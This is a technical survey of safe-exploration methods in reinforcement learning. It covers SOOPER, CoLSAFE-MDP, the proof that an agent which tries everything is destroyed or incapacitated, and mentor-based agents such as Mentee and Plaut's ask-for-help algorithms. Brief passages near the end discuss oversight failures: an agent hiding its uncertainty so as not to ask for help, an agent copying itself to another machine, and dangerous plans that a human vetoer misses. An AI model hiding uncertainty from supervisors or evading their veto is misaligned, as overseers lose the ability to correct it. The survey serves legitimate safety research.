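ORAC had three times as many unsafe events in training as COX-Q, and its final policy was about as safe. The choice between COX-Q and CAL depends on how long the final policy will be in use. COX-Q had 384 more unsafe events in training than CAL, but its rate of unsafe events per test drive was 0.5 percentage points lower. If the test rates were exact, the lower rate would offset the extra training events after 76,800 drives. The rates are uncertain, however, because each method had only one training run and a difference of 10 events in the tests could be chance. The cost limit in these experiments was practically zero, and COX-Q remained above it while collecting data.

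### Guarantees that hold during training

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents SOOPER, an algorithm that, like SWEET, starts with a cautious policy already known to be safe, such as one trained in a simulator or on previously recorded data. SOOPER guarantees that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 25 and the episode has already cost 15, the agent may take an action with an estimated further cost of 8 but not one with an estimate of 12. This example ignores that the algorithm gives later costs less weight. SWEET limits the average cost over many episodes, whereas SOOPER's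 check applies within each episode, so once a crash became predictable, the check would block a policy that always crashes.

The agent improves by practising in a learned model of its environment, where it can try dangerous actions without doing damage. A practice run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives only the reward that policy is expected to earn. It therefore learns ways to earn more reward without requiring a takeover. An extra reward for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain helps it improve the model.

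SOOPER's cumulative regret provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average performance approaches that of the best policy within the limit. In theory, the safety check doesn't reduce final reward beyond the reduction caused by the limit itself.

The proof requires that the cautious policy is safe, that the model's margins of error contain the truth, and that the environment changes smoothly, by known maximum amounts. In the experiments, the margins came from disagreement among several neural networks, with no guarantee that they were wide enough. SOOPER still met the limit in all five simulated tasks of the main comparison. It also met the limit on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around tyres to a goal, where it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward. SOOPER needs a reset after each episode, and its developers describe learning without resets as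 an open problem.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents an algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, that avoids the need for resets by letting the agent enter only places from which it can return. The paper's example is a Mars rover that doesn't know which ground is safe. The algorithm guarantees with high probability that the rover never enters an unsafe place, which is stricter than a limit on expected cost.

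The rover needs a safe area to start from, and it has to know in advance where each movement will take it and how abruptly the terrain can change. Suppose slopes above 20 degrees are unsafe and the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre. If the rover measures 10 degrees, with an error of at most 2, a spot one metre away can't be steeper than 17 degrees, so it is safe to enter. A spot two metres away could be as steep as 22 degrees, so the rover has to take more measurements first. It also checks that it can reach the new spot and return over ground it already knows to be safe.

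The rover first extends the safe area without regard to reward, so it may collect little reward during this phase. Once its uncertainty about safety in that area is small enough, it looks for the most rewarding policy there. In tests on recorded Martian terrain and artificial grids, CoLSAFE-MDP entered no unsafe places and found nearly three times as many safe ones as an earlier method, with far less computation.

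The final policy is nearly optimal only within the ground that the rover can certify as safe. If the best samples lie beyond a strip of dangerous ground, the rover will never collect them, even if the ground around them is safe. How far it can explore also depends on the designers' assumed limit on how fast the slope changes. If they cautiously set the limit at 10 degrees per metre, the spot one metre away could have a slope of 22 degrees, and the rover might never leave its starting area. If they set it too low, the safety guarantee no longer holds, and the rover may drive onto a slope it has wrongly classified as safe.

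## A proof that an agent which tries everything is destroyed or incapacitated

The Mars rover's guarantee holds only if its designers are right about how abruptly the ground can change. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider designers who assume almost nothing about the environment but still want their agent to eventually act as well as possible. They prove that, under one further assumption, such an agent will eventually either destroy itself or run out of real opportunities to do so.

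### Optimal from wherever the agent has ended up

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The environment never restarts, and the outcome of an action may depend on the entire history, so the agent may never be in the same situation twice. The only requirement is that a computer program could calculate the probabilities of the outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly says whether the number of the current step is prime.

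The value of a policy is the reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. In the most common version, each reward counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before:

$$V = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the next reward has a weight of 0.1, the one after it 0.09, and so on. The weights add up to 1, so an agent that receives the maximum reward at every step has a value of 1. All rewards after the next 44 steps together carry less than 1% of the weight.

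Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined two standards for such agents in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Let $h_{<t}$ be the history before step $t$, $V^\pi(h_{<t})$ the value of the agent's policy after that history, and $V^*(h_{<t})$ the highest value that any policy could have from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

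An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. Such an agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. A player who pulls the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps. The average gap goes to zero, but when $\gamma$ is 0.9 the gap jumps back to at least 0.1 at every mistake, so the player meets only the weak standard.

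Both standards compare the agent with the best policy available from its current position. In Kosoy's two-state example, an agent that takes the fatal action earns 0 forever, but so would any other policy from there, so the gap is zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that an agent that destroys itself on its first step therefore satisfies even the strong standard. Cumulative regret instead compares the agent's total reward with what it could have earned from the beginning.

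Asymptotic optimality thus resembles judging an agent only by its final policy, since losses during any finite period of learning don't count. Learning has no set end, so exploration has to fade away instead of stopping at a fixed time. Asymptotic optimality is also more lenient about traps than simple regret in a world with resets, where the final policy starts again from the initial state and scores badly if it enters a trap. Whether a trapped agent is asymptotically optimal depends only on what it does inside the trap.

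### How three asymptotically optimal agents explore

It is hard to meet either standard in every computable environment. Suppose an agent takes a random action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and some important feature of the environment appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so on average the agent explores at only one of them in its infinite life. Exploring more often would help in this environment, but in others the feature appears even more rarely.

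Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that do better. Each starts with a probability for every computable environment and updates these probabilities after every observation.

The first agent uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the discounted reward, and then draws again. The true environment always keeps some probability, so the agent draws it repeatedly and becomes familiar with its best policy. If another policy would earn more than this in a false environment, the agent eventually draws that environment, tries the policy and finds that it doesn't earn the expected reward.

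Leike and colleagues proved that this agent's expected gap goes to zero, which they call optimality in mean. They left open whether it is weakly optimal, although the 2020 paper lists it as weakly optimal. They also showed that it is not strongly optimal. In their counterexample, one action gives a reward of half a point at every step, while a two-step detour gives no reward unless a hidden path has opened, which could happen at any time. The agent can never rule out that the path has opened since it last looked, so it keeps checking. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, every failed check brings the gap back to at least 0.045.

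The other two agents, BayesExp and Inq, choose exploratory actions by how much they expect to learn from them, measured as the expected change in the probabilities they assign to possible environments. An observation that settles which of two environments is real gives one bit of information if both were equally likely, but only 0.08 bits on average if one already had a probability of 99%.

BayesExp explores in bursts. It starts a burst whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a gradually falling threshold, and during the burst it takes the actions it expects to learn the most from.

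Inq, the agent from the 2019 paper, considers exploratory expeditions of every length. At each step, it follows an expedition of $m$ steps with a probability proportional to the expected information, but never more than

$$\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition. For a three-step expedition, the probability limit is 1/36 per step, so the chance of deliberately completing all three steps is at most one in 46,656. If Inq committed to long expeditions in advance, its value would keep collapsing. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its exploration eventually fades. Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly optimal provided it doesn't become increasingly farsighted.

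Danger does not make BayesExp or Inq less likely to take an exploratory action. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, object that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows will very probably be extremely damaging or dangerous. The 2020 paper includes a test of three agents on a grid of 100 cells, each with a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave −30 points at every step forever. The agents initially believed the chance was one in four. All three explored until they fell into a trap.

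### Why the agent can never stop trying

Researchers had expected a result like this before the 2020 paper proved it. Leike and colleagues wrote that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since a trap might contain hidden treasure. John Aslanides, in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, warned that they must explore so boldly that they eventually fall into traps.

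The proof needs the No Heaven assumption, which is that the agent's value in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the agent does. Individual rewards can still reach the maximum. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the value never exceeds 0.53. The assumption excludes an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward and can count on it continuing, because such an agent has nothing better to find.

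The Try Everything lemma applies to any computable rule for what to do in a context, meaning a kind of situation that a program can recognise from the history. If the context occurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent will infinitely often follow the rule from that context for any chosen number of steps in a row.

Suppose a robot passes a red button every day. The proof that it must press the button infinitely often goes like this:

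1. Assume the opposite, for example that the robot might press the button 99 times and then never again, although it keeps passing it.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the 100th press and then gives a reward of 1 forever. A program for the real environment plus a counter is enough to compute it, so the robot's guarantee has to cover it too.
3. If the robot never makes the 100th press, it sees nothing that would distinguish the two environments. It therefore behaves the same way in both.
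4. In the second environment, pressing the button would have a value of 1 every time the robot passes it. The robot's own value stays clearly below 1, because it gets the same rewards as in the real environment, where there is no heaven. The gap therefore opens again at every pass and never settles at zero.
5. This contradicts strong optimality in the second environment, so the robot cannot stop after 99 presses. The same argument rules out every other number.

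Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to a sequence of actions, such as typing a code, by adding one action at a time. If the robot types all but the last digit infinitely often, it is infinitely often one keystroke away from a possible heaven, and the same contradiction follows if it stops completing the code.

The lower bound on simple regret for slot machines rests on the same kind of argument, but the player had to give up on a machine early to meet that guarantee, and here the agent can never give up. The second environment can be as implausible as we like, because the agent must succeed in every computable environment to meet the standard, including one in which the hundredth press of a button brings eternal bliss.

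For weakly optimal agents, the lemma covers only contexts that take up a lasting share of the agent's time. A robot that passes the button only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on could ignore the button, because the lost opportunities would hardly affect the average.

### From endless trials to certain destruction

Now suppose each press has a one in a thousand chance of blowing up the robot. If the robot never stops pressing, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

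Theorem 1 generalises this to any event $E$. In an environment without heaven, a strongly optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause $E$ or reach a point after which $E$ is "inaccessible". An event remains accessible if some recognisable context keeps occurring from which some computable rule, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent follows that rule again and again. After $N$ separate attempts,

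$$P(E \text{ has not happened}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

and this goes to zero as $N$ grows. Theorem 2 says the same for weakly optimal agents, but only if the opportunities take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

Cohen and colleagues focus on one event, the agent's destruction, and deliberately leave it undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. Either definition could fail if the agent had arranged for a copy to continue its work on another machine. The proof doesn't depend on the definition because it uses nothing specific to destruction, and it also applies to other events, such as the agent killing a bystander.

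Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if destruction becomes inaccessible to it before it is destroyed. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world must have lost much of its ability to act if it can no longer destroy itself, though they admit that a chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing. They note that staff at mental hospitals know a person can use even a pen to destroy themselves.

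The formal definition of "incapacitated" is broader than the word suggests. A fence that permanently keeps a robot from a cliff makes falling inaccessible, even if the robot can still do everything else. An explosion also counts as inaccessible if the risk of each button press shrinks fast enough, as it did for the agent that halved its risk at every step, because no fixed $\varepsilon$ then applies. The robot could still press the button at any time. Rohin Shah, in a summary for his newsletter, described the alternative to destruction as a world where destroying the agent is physically impossible, which he considered unlikely, but the theorem also allows for much more ordinary ways of becoming safe.

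### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected value according to its own beliefs, can also decide not to try.

In the paper's example, action 0 always pays half a point. Action 1 pays 1 point at every step from some unknown step $i$ onward and nothing before that, or it may never pay at all. The agent initially gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ a probability of

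$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, an agent that never tests action 1 has a value of 0.5. If it tests once at step 0, there is a 25% chance that the action already pays, in which case the agent can keep using it for a value of 1. Otherwise it earns nothing at that step and half a point at every later one, for a value of 0.45. The expected value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$$

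so the early test is worthwhile.

If the agent tests at step 100 and gets nothing, it can rule out all starting steps up to 100. The probability that action 1 will ever pay is then only 1/103. Even if it were certain to start paying in time for the next test, that test would be worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tests again. By the same calculation, a test is not worth running once the chance of success falls below one in eleven, which happens after a failed test at step 9 or later.

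If action 1 starts to give reward at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could for the rest of time, so it is not asymptotically optimal. At the start, though, it assigned a probability of only 0.5% to this happening after step 100. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep testing forever to exclude that loss. Here the agent misses only half a point of reward when a test fails, and an agent that a test could destroy would have more reason to stop.

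AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, is Bayes-optimal over all computable environments and assigns higher prior probability to those with shorter programs. It too may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given their theorem.

But whether it stops at a sensible point depends on its initial beliefs. Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior", a set of initial beliefs that makes the agent stick to almost any habit. This prior assigns high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps the habit, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The agent never sees evidence against this belief while it keeps the habit.

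For example, suppose the agent considers this environment ten times as likely as all the normal possibilities together. Deviating from the habit then has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it would bring the maximum reward in a normal environment. The agent will keep any habit with an expected value above 0.1. In a task that gives 1 point for each correctly predicted binary digit, such beliefs can keep an agent following a rule that gets only a third of the digits right, while random guessing would get half.

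Leike and Hutter consider these beliefs unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of natural beliefs that excludes them. Their result also makes Bayes-optimality by itself a weak reason to recommend a policy, because every computable policy, including doing nothing, is almost optimal under some initial beliefs.

On LessWrong, Wei Dai asked why the 2020 paper didn't recommend Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. The question was a response to *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a post by one of the paper's authors, who replied that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and staying safe better, but that nobody can say it will strike the right balance, since that depends on its initial beliefs.

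### How far the result reaches

The theorems don't specify when the agent will be destroyed. Designers could have an agent follow a fixed, cautious rule for its first trillion steps and only then start exploring like Inq. At one step per second, the cautious period would last over 31,000 years, and the agent would still count as strongly optimal. So the theorems don't show that an agent is likely to destroy itself during any realistic working life. But strong optimality also doesn't require the agent to perform well during those 31,000 years, so designers who want good results sooner need a different standard anyway.

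In their earlier work on Inq, Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy is strongly optimal across all computable environments, so no real program can meet the strong standard either. Theorem 1 is therefore about ideal agents, and applies to practical ones only to the extent that they try to approximate that ideal.

A commenter on the LessWrong post questioned the proof's enormous range of environments. The commenter argued that the proof relies on worlds whose rules suddenly change after one more try, whereas people know that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow and can do well without exploring so exhaustively. The author replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

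The objection is right about the proof. If designers can exclude every world in which another press of the button brings heaven, the robot may stop pressing. The Mars rover's designers do something similar when they assume a limit on how fast slopes can change. Cohen and colleagues justify the wide range by their interest in advanced agents in the real world, which no small set of states describes fully. That is a good reason not to rely on convenient assumptions, but it doesn't oblige designers to take every computable possibility equally seriously.

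The absence of resets is just as important. If somebody rebuilt the robot after every explosion, it could press the button forever and lose only the time each repair took. Leike and colleagues consider a weaker assumption than resets. They call an environment recoverable if an agent that has behaved as badly as possible for a long time can switch to the best policy and, from then on, do almost as well as an agent that followed it from the start. In such an environment, with suitable discounting, any agent that is optimal in mean also has an average regret per step that goes to zero.

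Shah agreed with the paper's main point but thought that some exploration can be safe. An agent with a reasonably reliable model of the world can explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that it won't cause permanent harm. He tries new foods this way, unsure whether he will like them but sure that they won't poison him. This doesn't conflict with the theorems, because such an agent gives up asymptotic optimality by refusing to try some things. The agent can still be mistaken about what is harmless, and it needs to have learned its model safely.

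Another commenter concluded that even weak optimality is too strong a requirement, and asked what weaker guarantee would still be useful without resorting to maximising expected value. The author said there was no really good answer, and offered only the paper's proposal, an agent called Mentee. It leaves exploration to a mentor and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

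## Letting a mentor explore on the agent's behalf

A trainee surgeon can learn which cuts are fatal by watching a senior surgeon and asking questions. Cohen and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for agents in worlds with traps, having proved that an agent which tries everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. When there is enough to learn, it lets the mentor act in its place and observes the result. The mentor can be a person or a program, but the agent's designers must trust it not to cause a disaster. The mentor's role is similar to that of the safe starting policies in constrained learning, except that the agent has no copy of the mentor's policy and can only ask for the next action.

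### How Mentee decides when to defer

Mentee starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment and to each policy the mentor might be following, from a list that has to include the mentor's actual policy. It updates its beliefs about the environment after every step, but it learns about the mentor's policy only from steps in which the mentor chose the action.

When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. How often it defers depends on how much it expects to learn from the mentor's actions. Cohen and colleagues illustrate expected information with a slot machine whose chance of paying out could initially be anything. By their measure, the first pull gives 0.28 bits on average. After ten pulls, half of them successful, the next one gives 0.06 bits, and after a hundred pulls, again half successful, it gives 0.007 bits.

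The probability that Mentee defers at a given step is

$$\beta = \sum_{m \ge 1} w_m \sum_{0 \le k < m} \min\left(\frac{\eta V_{m,k}}{m},\ 1\right), \qquad w_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from following the mentor for $m$ steps. Including these earlier values makes it more likely that a useful stretch of mentoring continues to its end. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee defers. The weights $w_m$ add up to 1 over all $m$ and $k$, with half of this total on single steps. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and Mentee expects 2 bits from one step, the single-step term adds 0.1 to the probability of deferring.

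The formula is nearly the same as the one for Inq, the strongly optimal agent from the previous section. But Inq looks for the most informative actions, however dangerous, while Mentee lets the mentor choose. Expected reward doesn't appear in the formula, so exploration still ignores performance, and its safety depends entirely on the mentor.

### What the guarantees cover

Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a Mentee that doesn't become increasingly farsighted. With probability 1, $\beta$ goes to zero, and

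$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \left[V^{\text{Mentee}}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0$$

so in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

Deferral fades for the same reason as Inq's exploration. If $\beta$ kept returning to some fixed positive level, Mentee would keep following the mentor through informative stretches and would eventually learn more than there is to learn, which is impossible. Once there is almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn. It can also predict what its own policy will earn, because it constantly observes the results. It chooses whichever policy it expects to earn most, so it can't keep doing worse than the mentor.

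An agent that always deferred would trivially match the mentor, but it would take up all the mentor's time and could never do better. Mentee can outperform the mentor, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The second guarantee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality. It still holds if Mentee falls into a trap, because the mentor could earn no more reward from there either. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. While Mentee is maximising reward, it may generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself.

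### A test on a grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues also ran Mentee in the grid experiment where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all fell into traps. The grid also had walls and dispensers. Each dispenser was at least five moves from the start and gave 1 point with a probability of 0.75. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the three other agents and more than its mentor. It deferred in about 6.7% of steps, so one mentor could in principle serve about 15 such agents if they never needed help at the same time. Mentee was sometimes slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had wandered off from it, which the researchers attribute partly to their approximate planning method.

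Mentee's initial beliefs probably helped to keep it safe between consultations. It assumed that an unknown cell had a one-in-four chance of being a trap, where it would lose 30 points per step. The expected loss from entering was therefore 7.5 points per step, far more than it could gain from a dispenser, so a reward-maximising agent had good reason to stay out. If Mentee had thought traps were extremely rare, it might have entered unknown cells in search of dispensers without consulting the mentor.

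### Kosoy's delegating agent

The agent in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* also consults an advisor, but it checks each of its own actions for safety. However, it needs a much simpler setting, with a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it.

The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes some optimal action with probability above ε. An ε-sane advisor can still perform badly. For example, on a row of slot machines where no pull does lasting harm, an advisor that pulls at random is ε-sane if ε is small enough.

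The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action here, the agent delegates the step.
3. It updates its beliefs after every step and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

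Suppose a robot has two equally likely hypotheses about a staircase. Under the first, the stairs are fatal and the advisor never uses them. Under the second, they are a safe shortcut that the advisor takes one time in five. When the robot draws the second hypothesis and wants to take the stairs, it delegates to the advisor, because the first hypothesis is still possible. If the advisor takes the stairs once, the robot knows they are safe. If the advisor goes around 14 times in a row, the probability of a safe shortcut falls to 4.2%. With a threshold of 5%, the robot then gives up on the stairs permanently.

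Each delegation is informative in this way, and the agent starts with limited uncertainty, so it can't need many. Discarding unlikely hypotheses also introduces some risk, since the true one may be among them, but without doing so the agent would have to delegate whenever there was any possibility of danger.

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy from the beginning, so the full loss from falling into a trap counts as regret. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the bound on average regret per step shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the bound on the number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Planning 16 times as far ahead halves the first bound and doubles the second. But the regret bound grows faster than the number of hypotheses. Increasing the number of hypotheses from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the bound by more than a thousand, which makes the result hard to apply to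 a complicated world.

### What an agent gains and loses by copying

Cohen and colleagues describe Kosoy's agent as taking only actions that it has seen the mentor take in the same state. The actual rule is a little looser, because the agent can also take an action it has never seen if every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out implies that the mentor might take it. The stricter version is still useful as a simple example.

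A delivery robot chooses one of four routes each day for 1,000 days. Route A earns 5 points a day, B earns 8 and C earns 10. Route D ends in a river, which destroys the robot. The mentor takes A on 90% of days, B on 10%, and never takes C or D. The robot initially knows nothing about the routes.

| Behaviour | Expected points in 1,000 days |
|---|---|
| Try every route once, in random order | 11.5 |
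| Let the mentor choose every day | 5,300 |
| Watch for 30 days, then gamble on C or D | about 5,000 |
| Watch for 30 days, then copy the best route seen | about 7,800 |
| Take route C from the start | 10,000 |

The robot that tries everything is certain to end up in the river within four days. The copying robot always survives, and it has a 96% chance of seeing route B during its 30 days of watching. If it does, it takes B every day and does better than its mentor. But it never discovers C, however long it watches, so it loses 2 points a day from then on.

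The robot can't tell C and D apart, since the mentor takes neither. Suppose it knows that an untried route will either earn it 10 points a day or destroy it. If the robot already earns 8 points a day and has a long time ahead of it, a single gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of destruction is below 20%. The acceptable chance is lower if people might be hurt too, because this calculation counts only the robot's lost earnings.

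Kosoy's guarantee requires an advisor that sometimes takes the best action, so it doesn't apply to this mentor. If the mentor took route C on 1% of days, the robot would see it after 100 days on average, and could then copy it for the remaining 900.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A list of actions seen in each state is of little use if the same state never occurs twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) lets the agent apply the mentor's answers to similar situations. In each round the agent sees a situation described by $n$ numbers and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs from all rounds, including those during learning. This product is its chance of getting through every round without catastrophe.

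The necessary assumption is called local generalisation. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the mentor's action there. Then for some constant $L$ and any two situations,

$$|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

so using the mentor's answer from a similar situation can't be much worse than using the right one. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of spots on X-rays. A spot of 3.1 mm probably carries about the same cancer risk as one of 3 mm. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail for a description that recorded only size, and the designers would need one that placed the two cases further apart.

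Local generalisation isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent which asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. For example, suppose that situations are numbers from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action, and that the other action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 0.00005. An agent that faces a million random situations but asks only 1,000 questions gets no information about at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about half of those, which leads to roughly 450,000 mistakes and leaves it with around a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

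They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is too simple to produce every possible pattern of answers. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It asks the mentor for help in a small, random share of rounds and reduces the weights of candidates that disagree with the mentor. In the other rounds it picks a candidate according to the weights, which keeps mistakes rare. To keep each mistake small, it then looks for the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor took the action this candidate proposes, and asks for help if that situation is too far away.

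Over $T$ rounds, and ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, the two bounds grow as

$$\text{regret} \sim T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \text{questions} \sim T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Total regret falls to zero, not just the average per round. But the number of questions depends heavily on $n$, which is how many numbers describe each situation. With a million rounds, the formula gives 100,000 questions for $n = 1$ and about 720,000 for $n = 10$. At $n = 10$, the share of rounds with a question would fall to 10% only after $10^{42}$ rounds. These are upper bounds, and a better algorithm might ask fewer questions, but they don't show that an agent in a complex world would become independent within any practical time.

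*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by the same three researchers and Juan Liévano-Karim, extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in worlds without resets. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state but then acts independently of the agent. An agent that falls into a trap therefore has high regret, unlike under Mentee's guarantee. Both the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero. The number of dimensions again matters, because halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten.

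The agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible policy with a mediocre advisor, as long as the advisor is safe and sometimes acts optimally.

### Can the agent tell what is unfamiliar?

Plaut points out that the algorithm needs perfect measurements of similarity, which is unrealistic. Experiments by his group in the video game CoinRun suggest that detecting unfamiliar situations may be difficult in practice. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. This failure resembles the one in Hubinger's maze with the green arrow.

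They then let the agent hand over to an expert for the rest of a level. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start. In the two best methods, the agent asked either when it had no clear preference among its actions or with a fixed probability at every step. With the second method, the longer the agent took, the more likely it was to get help. Plaut notes that the second method works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and that if the wrong goal were dangerous, help might come too late.

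### Caution without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), Liaw and Plaut consider an agent with nobody to ask. In each round the agent can use the policy it learned in training or abstain, which always gives a reward of 0 and no information. The trained policy earns a positive reward in a completely familiar situation, but it may do arbitrarily badly in very unfamiliar ones.

According to Plaut's account, the agent tries the trained policy only within a certain distance of the familiar situation and always abstains beyond it. Within that distance, it stops using the policy in any region where it has enough evidence of bad results. The proof assumes that situations arrive independently and that rewards change gradually with distance, so trials near the familiar situation can't lose too much reward. Under these assumptions, the agent's average regret goes to zero, measured against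 the best policy instead of a mentor's. But one bad action doesn't affect later situations in this model, so the result doesn't cover traps.

Plaut also reports a practical test of abstaining, in which language models could quit tasks that involved tools such as web browsers. Twelve models attempted 144 simulated tasks, and another language model rated each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment didn't include a prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the improvement may come partly from the reminder to be careful.

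### The limits of mentors

Every guarantee that involves a mentor depends on how safe the mentor is. If a mentor has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Cohen and colleagues reply that designers should choose a mentor suited to the danger, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. An existing program could also serve as the mentor if people trust it to be safe, even if it performs poorly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if a high-stakes application has no safe mentor, it may be better not to build the application.

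Even a safe mentor has limited time. Agents are meant to address this by deferring less often over time, but the theorems allow them to ask a great many times before the rate becomes low. Plaut accepts that the scheme could fail if there are too many agents per supervisor. He argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but he also studies how agents can be cautious without help, because commercial pressure may lead companies to deploy them unsupervised anyway. People may also respond too slowly, in which case the agent needs something harmless to do while it waits.

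A mentor may also fail to recognise the danger in an unfamiliar plan, which is a serious problem for schemes in which the agent proposes actions and a person vetoes the bad ones. Cohen and colleagues say that a veto would be better than Mentee if the person could reliably spot risky actions, because it interferes less with the agent. But they expect that in complex environments, some dangerous plans will be so strange that a mentor would never carry them out but also wouldn't see the danger. If the mentor chooses the exploratory actions, exploration avoids such plans without anyone having to understand them. However, the mentor isn't involved when Mentee is maximising reward, so Mentee may still carry out a strange plan if its beliefs wrongly favour it.

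An agent might also avoid asking because it has goals of its own. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty. He says he wants to use his approach in training, to produce agents that are uncertain about their objective and so have a reason to ask, not to catch misaligned agents after deployment. Hubinger's doubt from the earlier dispute, about how to build an agent with that uncertainty, remains.

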